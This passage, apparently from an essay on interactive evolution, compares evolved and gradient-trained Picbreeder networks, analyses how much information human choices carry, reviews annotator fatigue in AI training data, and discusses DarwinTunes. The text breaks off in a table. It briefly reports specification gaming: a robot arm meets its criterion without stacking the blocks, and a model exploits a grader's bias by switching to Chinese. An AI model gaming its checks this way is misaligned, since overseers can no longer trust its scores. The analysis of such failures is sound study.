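Later work suggests that the trouble came from combining a fixed target with a search that kept only the closest matches. Earle and colleagues report that evolution towards a single objective fails on Picbreeder's pictures, but that adding quality diversity helps. Quality diversity, which Adam Gaier and colleagues applied to this problem in 2019, keeps a collection of good candidates that differ from each other. It can still score pictures by their resemblance to a target, but it also keeps odd candidates that an ordinary search would discard, and some of them may turn out to be stepping stones. This supports the claim that stepping stones matter, but it weakens the claim that having a target is itself the problem.

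Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, works even better on these pictures. At each step, it calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error and adjusts all the weights together to reduce it. Kumar and colleagues used it to train networks to draw three Picbreeder pictures: the Skull, a butterfly and an apple. They used a simple error measure, the average squared difference between pixels. After 100,000 steps, the copies looked the same as the originals.

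The shape of the network made a large difference. When Kumar and colleagues kept the Skull network's evolved wiring but gave it random weights, gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts. It succeeded after they converted the network into an equivalent one with regular layers, in which every node connects to every node in the next layer, so that training had many more connections to adjust. Ordinary layered networks that used one standard function throughout could also learn the pictures.

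A target that misleads one search method may not mislead another. NEAT makes a few random changes at a time and keeps the result if it scores well, so it depends on a chain of small changes that each look like progress. Gradient descent can adjust thousands of weights in a coordinated way, and Kumar and colleagues found that it reached the Skull fairly directly, without building up symmetry first.

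### A misled search and a gamed score

The robot arm satisfied its criterion without stacking the blocks, whereas the Skull runs never satisfied theirs. When other runs did pass the threshold, the picture looked roughly as it should. The score described the picture Woolley and Stanley wanted fairly well, but it was a poor guide to producing it.

The two problems also need different remedies. A fuller specification might have stopped the arm from flipping the block, but a more exact description of the Skull would not have helped NEAT and might have made things worse. A stronger search makes gaming more likely, but with the Skull the better algorithm reached the picture that the weaker one had missed.

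Woolley and Stanley's results are therefore evidence about misleading targets, and provide little evidence on whether human choice prevents specification gaming. A breeder who likes whatever turns up has no fixed target to mislead them, but one determined to get a butterfly could be misled in the same way as the program, by repeatedly picking whatever looks most like a butterfly.

### Two networks that draw the same Skull

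Kumar and colleagues' copy of the Skull looks right, so it succeeds completely by the measure used in training. They argue that it is still a poor copy because of how the network produces the picture.

A network that draws a picture is unusually easy to inspect. Each node returns a number for every pixel, so a program can draw any node's output as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate nodes correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The layered version of this network contains only 24 distinct patterns, and the rest of its nodes pass copies forward. In the trained network, the nodes show an irregular, finely detailed patchwork with no obvious connection to a skull, and the two sides match only in the final output, after 12 layers.

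Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles a single idea in several disconnected pieces. The trained skull network, for example, draws the two halves of the skull separately, although they are nearly the same. "Entangled" means that things that should be independent affect each other. In the trained apple network, weights that change the size of the apple also change its stem. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which handles each regularity once and keeps separate features separate. Kumar and colleagues compare it to a program that defines each function once and reuses it, and compare a fractured entangled representation to a program with the same logic pasted into many places with small variations.

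They then varied one weight at a time over a range of values and redrew the picture for each value. In the evolved Skull network, one weight opens the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swings the stem around the top of the apple. Most of these changes leave a recognisable skull or apple. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually distorts the picture in a meaningless way and breaks its symmetry.

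This would matter to anyone who wanted to breed further from the picture. A Picbreeder user who branches from the evolved Skull sees offspring made by changes of this sort, many of them skulls with different expressions. Offspring of the trained copy would mostly be damaged skulls. If Kumar and colleagues are right, two pictures that look equally good can differ greatly as stepping stones, and no score based on the picture alone could detect the difference.

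The trained network might be well organised in a way that doesn't show when its nodes are examined one at a time, since the same information can be spread across a layer in many ways. Kumar and colleagues tested this by recombining the nodes of each layer into the patterns that account for most of its variation. These patterns were slightly more orderly but still very different from those of the evolved network. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, which should give similar results however the information is spread. After these changes, the evolved network still produced coherent skulls and the trained one did not.

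The evidence is still narrow. The side-by-side comparison covers only three of the thousands of pictures available on the site, and the networks were judged tidy or untidy mainly by eye. Kumar and colleagues tried to choose examples that were representative and showed each network at its best, and they published the full set of weight changes. They also cite a 2018 study by Joost Huizinga, Stanley and Jeff Clune, which found that well-organised networks were common on Picbreeder. That finding makes it less likely that the three are flukes, but it doesn't add any trained copies to the comparison.

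Kumar and colleagues think the main cause is the order of discovery, because the Skull's ancestors had symmetry before they had a face, and later details could build on that symmetry. Starting from small networks, as NEAT does, may also help. But Woolley and Stanley's target runs started small too and still produced oversized networks, which suggests to Kumar and colleagues that having no single objective matters more than the algorithm. They do not claim that gradient descent always produces a fractured network.

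They also suggest that large language models, which learn by gradient descent, may have the same flaw. One of their examples is GPT-3, a model from 2020, which added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets it right with every kind of object. Kumar and colleagues point out that better answers don't prove better organisation, as the copied Skull shows. But this also means that a model's answers alone can't settle whether it has the flaw, and the comparison between a network that draws one picture and a model trained on much of the internet is still an analogy.

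### Follow-up work in 2026

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether tidy organisation has practical benefits. When a neural network learns something new, it tends to lose some of what it had already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Lehman and Stanley trained each of the same three evolved networks on only part of its picture. In one task, training gradually opened the skull's mouth and then closed it again. They repeated this for 30 cycles and measured how far the rest of the picture had drifted from the original.

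On four tasks of this kind, the evolved networks drifted less than networks that had learned the same pictures by gradient descent, even though Lehman and Stanley had searched for the settings that worked best for the trained networks. On a fifth task, which added an arbitrary X to one side of the skull, all the networks forgot a lot. They expected this, because an X on one side doesn't fit a network organised around symmetry.

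The first four tasks gave the evolved networks an advantage, since Lehman and Stanley had made the altered pictures by changing single weights in those networks. To avoid this, they had an image-editing model draw two new versions of the skull, one with an open mouth and one with a smaller nose. Over 120 cycles the evolved network again forgot less, but its pixel error was higher than the trained network's for the first 26 to 67 cycles. They also say that some of the generated pictures they tried worked better than others.

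Two other checks support the idea that organisation made the difference. Adding spare nodes to the evolved networks increased forgetting, even though every original weight could still be adjusted. And when Lehman and Stanley trained ordinary networks to group pixels as the evolved ones did, forgetting fell significantly in three of the four tasks. These experiments use the same three pictures, and both researchers worked on the 2025 paper, so they add detail about the known examples but don't widen the sample.

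Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) report in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that gradient descent can find compositional solutions, which build a picture from reusable parts, but only in a narrow range of network depths and levels of connectivity. This suggests that the fracturing depends partly on the shape of the network, not only on having a target.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept the target and added a second criterion. One network learns to draw the butterfly while another learns to compress the patterns in the first network's nodes. The first network is penalised when its patterns are hard to compress. Regular patterns compress more easily, so the penalty favours them. In their successful runs, more of the nodes were symmetrical and many showed the butterfly's main features. Lehman and Stanley are co-authors, and the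 paper revises a suggestion from 2025 that only an open-ended search like Picbreeder's might produce such networks.

The method did not always work. Results depended on the random starting weights, and badly chosen settings could stop the network from learning the picture properly. The penalty is also a written score, and both successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately than a network trained without it. Sheppard and colleagues think training had traded some accuracy for patterns that were easier to compress.

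## How much one person's choices can tell a search

Gradient descent, which trained the copies of the Skull, gets feedback on every weight in the network at every step. A person breeding pictures gives the program a few clicks per screen and eventually gets tired. The person's influence on the search depends on how much information each click gives and how long the person can keep choosing reliably.

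### Bits per choice

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of n equally likely items conveys log₂ n bits, so a single pick from Picbreeder's 15 pictures conveys at most log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits, and twenty generations of single picks convey at most about 78 bits. Real sessions convey less because some picks are predictable. For example, if a breeder would only choose between two of the 15 pictures, the pick conveys at most one bit.

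Dawkins's weasel sentence is one of 10^40 possible strings. Singling it out takes about 133 bits, so someone who could only pick one of 15 candidates at a time would need about 34 picks, more than most people will make. Specifying a colour picture of 500 by 400 pixels from scratch would take 4.8 million bits. With 78 bits, a breeder can only choose among the pictures that the networks and mutations readily produce, which is why Picbreeder's choice of functions matters so much.

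Choosing several parents can convey more information. There are 455 ways to choose three pictures from 15, so that choice can carry up to 8.8 bits. Picbreeder's users could choose from one to 14 pictures, which gives 32,766 possible selections, or about 15 bits. But the program uses the extra information loosely because it breeds from the chosen parents at random. Each additional parent weakens the influence of the others, so choosing 14 pictures does little more than reject one.

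An automatic search receives far more information than one person's choices provide. When Woolley and Stanley tried to breed the Skull automatically, each run lasted 30,000 generations, and the program scored 150 candidates in every generation. A complete ranking of 150 candidates can convey up to 873 bits, as much as 11 sessions of 20 single picks. Much of the information was redundant because every score came from comparison with the same picture, and none of the runs reached the Skull.

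A population also cannot store all the information that a formula could supply. Montañez (2013), in *Information Transmission Through Genetic Algorithm Fitness Maps*, treats a genetic algorithm as a communication channel. The number of bits a fitness function can hold grows in proportion to the number of possible candidates, while the number a population of limited size can store grows, on average, only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, similarly calculates an upper limit on how much information selection can put into a genome at a given mutation rate. So a person and a formula probably differ less in how much information they add to the genome than in how much they send.

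### When people stop

Takagi gives 10 to 20 generations as the usual limit, but the number of candidates a person can compare at once is also limited. The screen sets that limit for pictures, while for sounds it is the listener's memory, since the candidates have to be played one after another.

In *Promoting Creative Design in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, Kowaliw, Dorin and McCormack (2011) recorded how long people continued when nobody told them to stop. Visitors to a website and a Melbourne gallery bred abstract images by picking one of 16 at a time. Across 96 usable responses, the median session lasted 9.5 generations and the mean was 12.95, and a sizeable minority continued much longer. Each pick conveys at most four bits, so the median session conveyed at most 38. These figures are probably too high for the average visitor, since about 40% of the people who started never completed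 the survey, and the researchers left out some who had bred for fewer than three generations. The median is close to the 11 generations per published picture on Picbreeder.

People may also stop because they are satisfied. Kowaliw and colleagues found almost no correlation between how long a session lasted and how much people liked the results. Takagi writes that many tasks need few generations because results improve quickly at first.

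A person's idea of a good result can also change during a search. Suga, Ogata and Sugano (2008), in *Human-Adaptive Robot Interaction Using Interactive EC with Human-Machine Hybrid Evaluation*, built a robot whose behaviour people evolved by rating it, and report that "preferences easily change in interaction". Woolley and Stanley's *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) treats such changes as likely and beneficial because they free evolution from a rigid definition of fitness. Changes of mind are a problem in tasks such as fitting a hearing aid, where later choices need to agree with earlier ones, but they do no harm when a Picbreeder user switches from evolving eggs to evolving teapots.

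### Random error and consistent bias

Even people whose preferences stay the same don't always choose what they prefer. Sometimes the error is random, as when a hand slips or the person stops caring and clicks anywhere. If three clicks in ten land at random on any of the 15 pictures and the rest land on the favourite, each click conveys about 2.0 bits instead of 3.9, and the person needs about twice as many generations to give the program the same amount of information. Simulations in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) showed the same kind of effect. The more ratings the researchers replaced with random ones, the more slowly the system settled on a good strategy.

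A consistent bias adds up to a larger error than random mistakes of the same size, which partly cancel. Suppose each pick leaves the picture one shade lighter or darker than the person wanted. After 20 generations, the picture will typically be four or five shades off if the direction is random, but 20 shades off if every pick is too light. After 100 generations, it will typically be 10 shades off in the random case and 100 in the biased one. A person who noticed the change could correct it, but they may not notice if the bias is in how they see the picture.

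A bias can steer breeding only if it favours something that offspring inherit. Suppose a tired person always clicks the picture in the top left corner. If the program shuffles the pictures, this has the same effect as clicking at random. If that corner always holds a copy of the previous parent, the search stays at that parent. But if the person always clicks the brightest picture, the pictures will get brighter.

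Automated training shows a similar pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of programs that mark AI models' answers during training, reports that consistent marking errors act much like noise unless the model can exploit them, in which case it may learn to work around the program. One program wrongly rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

Some consistent errors don't change which candidate wins. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) corrupted the ratings used to train reward models. Accuracy on one benchmark was 0.804 with a quarter of the labels random, 0.757 with half random, and 0.532, close to guessing, with all of them random. Shifting the ratings systematically made almost no difference, presumably because someone who rates everything more strictly still ranks the answers in the same order.

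Takagi's claim that evolution tolerates inconsistent judgement is based on simulations that used fluctuations measured in real people's ratings. The simulations are therefore good evidence that a search still works when ratings vary around a stable preference, but they don't show that it works when tiredness shifts the preference in one direction.

### What tiredness does to judgement

Studies of fatigue in interactive evolution have mostly measured how long people continue or how tired they feel, and less often how their choices change. More evidence of such changes comes from people who label text or compare answers for AI research. Many of these workers are paid to finish a set amount, whereas a bored Picbreeder user can just leave, so the workers' choices probably show more of the effects of continuing while tired.

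Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the effects of strain average out over many labels if it affects each rater independently and in no particular direction. Collecting more labels won't remove those effects, however, if strain pushes many raters the same way for a long time. They present this as a hypothesis to test and have no measurements of their own. Breeding by hand does not average a person's picks. Each pick produces offspring immediately, although the person has a chance to correct it on the next screen.

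*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. As the work went on, two of the three also gave the same label several times in a row more often, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as labelling on autopilot.

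The evidence that the students labelled on autopilot is modest. The average run of identical labels rose from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets to between 1.7 and 1.9, but a shuffled list with the dataset's overall mix of labels would have runs of about 1.6, and a batch with more neutral tweets could produce the same rise. The students also got faster, but speed did not predict agreement. The best predictor was how far apart in time they labelled the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day passed. Labelling was more spread out in time for the later batches, apparently in part because of exams and deadlines. This looks more like judgement drifting from day to day than a steady decline as they labelled more, though students who labelled a tweet in the same minute may have been sitting together, which could also explain their agreement.

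Falling agreement doesn't show whether the errors tend in one direction. *WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026) describes a Ukrainian project on stereotypes that offers stronger evidence that they do. Annotators reviewed sets of sentences and could reject the ones that broke the rules. All six annotators who reviewed at least 40 items rejected fewer after their twentieth. If each had been equally likely to become stricter or more lenient, the chance of all six becoming more lenient would have been 1 in 64. Either tiredness or getting used to the material would explain this.

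In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether phrases in research papers were annoying, and the researchers secretly repeated 80 items for each. The first annotator gave the same label 61 times and the second 67 times. The first annotator's changes were balanced, as random error would be, with three items becoming annoying and four ceasing to be. The second annotator found more phrases annoying in the later batch, labelled on a different day, but the rate was flat within each batch.

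People are inconsistent even without a long session. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers and repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, and their slight preferences were the least consistent. Ignoring ties, we would expect this level of agreement if each person had a fixed preference and reported it correctly 80% of the time. A comparison with a 20% error rate conveys about 0.28 bits, while an error-free one can convey one bit. People also don't reliably notice such errors. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice when researchers swapped the answer they had chosen for the one they had rejected.

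A steady pace isn't good evidence of careful judgement either. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators each read 60 pairs of 450-word stories. One of the faster annotators, a professional reader, kept a steady pace and showed no sign of rushing. But agreement within the group was low, and the researchers accept that noisy judgements may have contributed. Abdulmumin and colleagues had also found that speed was a poor guide to agreement.

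Tiredness would most plausibly produce a consistent bias by leading people to take shortcuts. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to show that people comparing two answers tend to skip the later part, especially of the one they reject. This happens without any measured tiredness, but tiredness would presumably encourage it. Training a model on such choices would reward good openings more than good endings. A tired breeder choosing among pictures could similarly favor whatever stands out at a glance, such as high contrast or something resembling a face.

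On this evidence, tiredness and inattention clearly add random error and sometimes also shift judgement in one direction. It is less clear whether these shifts are large enough to redirect a breeding session of 10 or 20 generations, particularly when the person can go back or stop.

### Asking easier questions

One remedy is a coarser rating scale, which makes each judgement less tiring. Takagi points out that nobody can tell a candidate worth 62 points out of 100 from one worth 63, and that trying to is tiring. In the tests he cites, a scale of five or seven levels reduced fatigue significantly. A rating out of 100 can convey 6.6 bits and a rating out of five only 2.3, but much of the difference is noise. In simulations, the coarser scale made the search noticeably worse only after tens or hundreds of generations, by which time most people would have stopped.

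Another approach is to show a person two candidates at a time and ask which is better. This helps with sounds and animations. A knockout tournament among 16 candidates takes 15 comparisons. It finds a winner but ranks the others poorly. For example, the losing finalist isn't necessarily the second-best candidate.

Comparisons are also quicker than detailed scoring, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), a test of ways to judge written work. Comparing two answers took a median of 1.92 minutes, against 4.73 for scoring with a list of criteria. Comparisons also more reliably identified the answers that researchers had designed to be better. However, about 66% of their advantage over chance was associated with answer length. Longer answers may be better, but if people are partly using length as a shortcut, a search guided by their choices would favour long answers.

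A person can also tell the program more than which candidate they like. Takagi describes a system for reconstructing a suspect's face in which the user could lock a feature that looked right. The program then stopped mating and mutation from changing the genes for that feature. Locking features narrows the search, but the user has to study parts of the face as well as the whole and make extra clicks.

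### Letting a program do some of the choosing

Other remedies reduce the number of candidates a person has to rate by having a program predict some of the ratings. One system that Takagi describes bred 200 candidates, predicted the person's rating of each from its similarity to ones they had already rated, and displayed only the ten with the highest predictions. In Suga and colleagues' robot system, people rated a few representative candidates and the program estimated the ratings of the rest.

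Predictions of this kind depend on earlier ratings remaining valid. Takagi (2008), in *New Types of IEC Applications and Latest Research on Reducing User Fatigue*, explains that people rate candidates relative to the others on the screen, so a 3 in one generation may not mean the same as a 3 in the next. One correction is to copy a candidate into the next generation. If the person gave it a 3 the first time and a 2 the second, the other candidates have probably improved, and the program adds one point to every rating in the new generation. Errors accumulate as the program repeats this, but the correction still improved the predictions. It can't account for a real change of taste. Even accurate predictions may not help the user, since a program that arranged candidates by predicted rating predicted well in simulations but did not significantly reduce people's fatigue.

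A program can also limit what the search can produce. *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018) proposes restricting breeding to one class of images, such as faces or shoes, so that the user spends less time finding something worth developing. Someone breeding shoes will then never find any other kind of image. Branching also lets people skip the early generations, without limiting them to one class.

Kowaliw and colleagues tried to make each screen of 16 images more varied. The program bred 15 in the usual way and used the last place to test one of three methods. The first inserted a new random image. The second made 160 mutated images and picked the one least like a stored collection of 12,000, judging similarity by the variation in hue and saturation and the distribution of brightness. The third used a measure the researchers call creativity. The program bred ten offspring from each of 16 candidates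 and chose the candidate whose offspring most often fell where the stored images did not. This favoured images likely to lead to something new, even if they looked ordinary themselves.

The program assigned each user one method at random. Afterwards, users rated, from 1 (best) to 5, their final image and the images they had seen along the way.

| Average rating (lower is better) | Creativity measure (41 people) | Random image (30) | Distance measure (25) |
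|---|---|---|---|
| Final image: appealing | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.40 |
| Final image: novel | 1.89 | 2.34 | 2.58 |
| Images along the way: creative | 2.23 | 2.77 | 3.13 |
| Images along the way: novel | 2.42 | 2.72 | 3.43 |

The distance measure did worst, and Kowaliw and colleagues think it kept pushing the population away from whatever the user had chosen. The creativity measure had the best average on every question, and 55% of its users felt they could control the quality of the images, compared with 31% with random images. But its advantage over random images was uncertain. The clearest differences had p-values of 0.08 and 0.09, meaning chance alone would produce differences that large roughly one time in 12, and the researchers made 18 such comparisons. People's final images were not significantly more appealing.

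Users also rarely picked the image that the creativity measure had supplied. That image could still affect the result, because the program sometimes mated the chosen image with others on the screen. The experiment didn't test whether any of the methods made people less tired, so it is better evidence about variety than about fatigue.

Woolley and Stanley gave novelty a larger role. Their user chooses interesting candidates as usual but can also ask the program to fill the next screen with descendants that behave in new ways. The program can try many candidates between human choices without anyone having to look at them. They reported that the combination solved problems faster than fully automatic searches, including novelty search on its own, and produced simpler networks. However, somebody has to write a formula for how different two candidates are. The formula doesn't specify what is good,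 but it influences which candidates the person sees, and Kowaliw and colleagues' distance measure is an example of how that can go wrong.

### Using gaze as the choice

One way to save people effort is to stop asking them to choose. In *Eye-Tracking Evolutionary Algorithm to minimize user's fatigue in IEC*, Pallez, Collard and colleagues (2008) replaced clicking with an eye tracker, so the person only has to look at the candidates and indicate when they have finished. The program measures how long they looked at each candidate, how often they returned to it and how intense their mental effort seemed to be, and combines these measurements into a fitness value. The companion paper, *Towards a human eye behavior model by applying Data Mining Techniques* (2008), identifies choosing how to combine them as the main difficulty.

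The formula that combines gaze measurements into a score is itself a fitness function, and it rewards whatever attracts the eye. Stray glances only add random error, but people may also stare at a picture because it is confusing, ugly, bright or full of detail, whether or not they like it. Offspring can inherit all of these qualities, so the search would produce more of them. Somebody breeding chairs with an eye tracker might look longest at the strangest one and have no way to tell the program that they would never buy it. Sims's floor sensors in Paris had a similar weakness, although visitors there had to decide where to stand.

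Pallez and colleagues tested gaze-guided search on an interactive version of one-max, a standard exercise in which the best string of 0s and 1s is the one with the most 1s. Because the right answer is known in advance, the exercise can test whether gaze can guide a search, but not whether people look longest at what they like.

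## What spreads when people choose by look, popularity or use

People may not look longest at what they like, and ratings, votes and usage records can also differ from what people want. A search that uses these measures to choose which candidates to breed from can therefore favor candidates people don't want. How much harm this does depends on how much the person choosing can tell about a candidate from what they see of it.

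### What the selector sees and what the selector wants

Human choice can be gamed when two candidates can seem identical to the selector although only one has the quality the selector wants. If no such pair can exist, every candidate that looks right has that quality. Otherwise the selector has no way to favour the good candidate, so chance and mutation determine which of the two becomes common, and often many more of the possible candidates look right than have the wanted quality.

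When someone breeds a picture for pleasure, what they see and what they want are nearly the same. They differ slightly because a picture that stands out among 15 others for a few seconds may become tiresome after a year on the wall.

The gap between how good something seems and how good it is widens when some of its properties are hidden. A mechanism can look sound and jam, a program can work on every example its user tries and fail on the next, and an answer can convince or flatter the person who asked and still be false. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* (Sinclair, Ursell and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction between technology and art. A canoe is tested by the outside world, whatever people think of it, whereas a tune is tested mainly by what people experience when they listen.

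Secretan and colleagues suggest several uses for a site like Picbreeder, which differ in how well people could judge what they choose. In the near term, they think, people could breed patterns to paint on cars, clothes or furniture. Later, a company might let the public breed the products themselves and manufacture the most popular designs. People can judge a painted pattern by looking at it, but they cannot tell from a picture of a car how well it brakes. Secretan and colleagues also mention synthesised voices and intelligent agents. A listener can judge most of a voice by hearing it, but somebody who watches an agent for a minute learns little about what it will do in other situations.

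### Weeds that look like rice

A look-alike can evolve without any intent to deceive. Farmers in Asia have traditionally planted and weeded rice by hand, and one of their worst weeds is barnyard grass. The biologist Kenneth Olsen explains in Sustainability Times that farmers easily find and remove any weed that sticks out. The plants they miss survive and produce seed, and over hundreds of generations some strains have come to resemble rice closely enough to escape weeding. Biologists call this Vavilovian mimicry, after the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov.

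*Hiding in plain sight*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes genomic evidence for this history that Chinese researchers and biologists at the university published in 2019. They compared barnyard grass that resembles rice with barnyard grass that doesn't, both from the Yangtze River basin. The main difference was in the tillers, the side shoots that grow from the base of a grass. The mimics hold their tillers at a small angle, so a young plant looks like a rice seedling.

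Genome analysis indicates that the mimics descended from the ordinary form as recently as 1,000 years ago and went through a genetic bottleneck, a period in which few plants left descendants. Heavy weeding would cause a bottleneck, but so would a few plants colonising a new area. More specific evidence for weeding is that the parts of the genome showing signs of selection contained 87 genes thought to influence the plant's shape, including LAZY1, which has a key role in controlling tiller angle. Nobody recorded the weeding, so the link to farmers is an inference, but weeding would explain why selection acted on the plant's shape.

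Farmers wanted grain but weeded by the shape of young plants. At first, shape was presumably a good guide to which plants were rice, but pulling out the plants that looked wrong left weeds that looked more like rice, so shape became a worse guide. The weeds resemble rice as seedlings, which is probably when weeding mattered most. Fan Longjiang, one of the researchers, described the process to Zhejiang University as "unintentional selection similar to domestication". *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, an essay by another member of the project, remarks that this may be the only kind of mimicry in which the "predator or dupe" is human.

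Weeding more carefully by the same signs would have cleared more weeds that year, but the best mimics would have survived and the farmers' problem would have continued. To do better, a farmer would have to check some feature that still differed between the crop and the weed, and that feature would then come under selection too.

The weeds evolved over hundreds of generations and in huge numbers, whereas someone who looks at 15 candidates in each of 20 generations sees only 300. A short session is therefore unlikely to produce a look-alike that needs a long series of improvements. It can still produce one if look-alikes are common from the start, as they would be among designs for machines that nobody has built.

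### DarwinTunes

Nearly everything about a sound, as about a picture, is apparent to the person judging it. *Evolution of Music by Public Choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012) reports on DarwinTunes, an experiment on a public website that tested whether the tastes of thousands of strangers could turn random noises into music. Bob MacCallum, who works on mosquito genomics at Imperial College London, wrote the program and ran the project with the evolutionary biologist Armand Leroi.

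The program kept a population of 100 loops, each eight seconds long. Listeners rated them on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it". According to Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012), after listeners had rated a batch of 20 loops, the program paired the ten with the best ratings and mixed the musical elements of each pair to produce 20 new loops. The new loops, which also contained random mutations, replaced the whole batch, including their parents.

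Inside Science's *Evolution Produces Tasteful Tunes* (2012) reports that every loop was limited to four bars of four beats and the 12-tone scale of Western music. MacCallum avoided the sounds of real instruments because some listeners might reject a loop just for containing, say, an accordion. The researchers started with two random loops and let the population evolve for 100 generations without selection, to build up variety, before anybody rated it.

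In all, 6,931 listeners gave 85,533 ratings over 2,513 generations. Inside Science reported that there were 50,480 loops, so each received about 1.7 ratings on average. Whether a loop left offspring therefore often depended on one or two people, who did not see each other's ratings.

The site's ratings alone could not show that the music had improved, because the audience changed over time and people judge each loop against the others they have just heard. So the researchers ran a separate test in which volunteers rated loops from different generations without knowing how old each one was, and they preferred the later ones. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* reports that average appeal rose rapidly for about 600 generations and then levelled off. About three-quarters of the generations came after that point.

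MacCallum and colleagues also used software to measure how clear each loop's chords were and how complex its rhythm was. Both measures rose for the first 500 or 600 generations and then stalled. Loops that scored higher on them tended to be more appealing, but the two measures together accounted for only a small part of the appeal. New Atlas describes a control in which loops reproduced without any human choice. By generation 100, the loops that people had selected scored much higher on both measures than the control loops, so the program's built-in tendencies don't explain the rise.

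### Why the music stopped improving

The researchers estimated the combination of chord clarity and rhythmic complexity that listeners would like best, and found that the loops had plateaued before reaching it. This suggests that the eight-second loops could still have improved.

They then used the Price equation, a general formula from evolutionary biology that splits the change in a population's average into an effect of selection and an effect of inheritance. In a batch where the ten parents leave equal numbers of offspring, it comes down to

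change in average appeal = (parents − whole batch) + (offspring − parents),

where each term is the average appeal of that group. The first bracket measures selection. The second measures how faithfully parents pass on their appeal, and it is negative when mixing and mutation spoil what made the parents good.

Suppose a batch averages 3.0 and listeners pick ten parents that average 3.4, so selection contributes 0.4. If the offspring average 3.3, inheritance takes away 0.1 and the batch has improved by 0.3. If the offspring average only 3.0, inheritance takes away the whole 0.4. The listeners have chosen just as well in both cases, but in the second case the music stays where it was. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

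MacCallum and colleagues found that the plateau came mostly from loops inheriting their parents' qualities less faithfully. Scientific American gives two likely reasons. Mixing two parents can separate elements that only sound good together, and mutations may easily damage the structures that make a loop pleasing. Random noise has little for a mutation to spoil, which would explain why the problem appeared only after the loops had begun to sound like music. The biologist Chris Adami made a similar argument in a commentary summarised by the BEACON Center, an evolution research centre. Chord clarity and rhythmic complexity tended to occur together in the loops, and mating was probably breaking up the combination.

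The program made this worse by discarding the parents. If a good loop's few offspring all turned out poor, the population lost it permanently. Picbreeder kept every published picture, and the structure NEAT adds tends to preserve what is already there. Keeping the best loops would have stopped the population from losing them, but it would not have made better ones easier to find. Leroi told Scientific American that the team wanted to adjust the rates of mutation and mixing to see whether the loops could get closer to the peak.

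DarwinTunes weakens the argument that merged votes cancel out. It applied everyone's ratings to a single population, as the Living Image Project did, and its music still improved. It was also much faster, needing about 34 ratings per generation where the Living Image Project needed roughly 330. But its listeners may have agreed with each other more than people who breed pictures do. Most of them probably preferred clear chords to noise, whereas some people breeding pictures want faces and others want spirals.

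### Whose taste the ratings recorded

The blind test is good evidence that the ratings tracked what listeners enjoyed over eight seconds, but weaker evidence about whether they would want to keep the loops. Imperial College London invited people to download the loops as ringtones, which they would hear many times, and Leroi said of the music, "you don't want to listen to them all night". Sharon Levy, who teaches music literature at the Juilliard School, objected in Inside Science that much of what people value in Western music lies in how a composer develops material over a long time. Ratings of the loops could not select for that development because nobody can hear it in eight seconds.

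The result also depends on who took part. Leroi suspected that many of the raters were "little ravers" breeding the kind of dance music they already liked, and MacCallum claimed only that the music had become more pleasing to Western people. Sinclair and colleagues argue more generally that if the value of a piece lies in the experiences it gives people, its measured value depends on whose experience the researchers study, since a death metal track can give one person great satisfaction and another misery. A rising average shows only that the loops suited this audience better, and showing anything more would require other audiences.

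Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012), in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, object to treating DarwinTunes as a model of how real music changes. In DarwinTunes, new variants arise at random and people only choose among them, whereas real musicians change what they pass on, and tend to do so in particular directions. They cite experiments in which people learned an artificial language from the previous learner's output. The languages acquired basic properties of real ones without any selection, because the learners' errors had a consistent bias. MacCallum's team replied that nobody had yet done the equivalent experiment with sounds, and that their analysis could separate the effects of selection and biased changes if somebody did.

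The control population answers this objection for DarwinTunes, since random variation without choice did not produce the same rise. The objection is stronger when the result is applied elsewhere. A tune can spread because people like it or because it is easy to remember and repeat, and a count of how far it has spread does not show which.

### Ratings on Picbreeder

Ratings had less power on Picbreeder than on DarwinTunes. A visitor could branch from any published picture, whatever its rating, so ratings only affected which pictures visitors were likely to notice. The front page showed top-rated pictures, the pictures people had branched from most often, recent pictures with good ratings, and eight pictures chosen at random each time the page loaded. A top-rated picture had at least three ratings and an average of 3.0 or more. The random selection gave unpopular and unrated pictures a chance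 to be seen. The site also ranked its users by how many of their pictures from the previous 120 days had entered the top-rated category.

By 2010, 763 pictures were top-rated, about a tenth of the total. Secretan and colleagues compared them with published pictures in general. A picture's children, in the last row, are pictures people published after branching from it.

| Average per picture | All published pictures | Top-rated pictures |
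|---|---|---|
| Ratings received | 1.37 | 4.41 |
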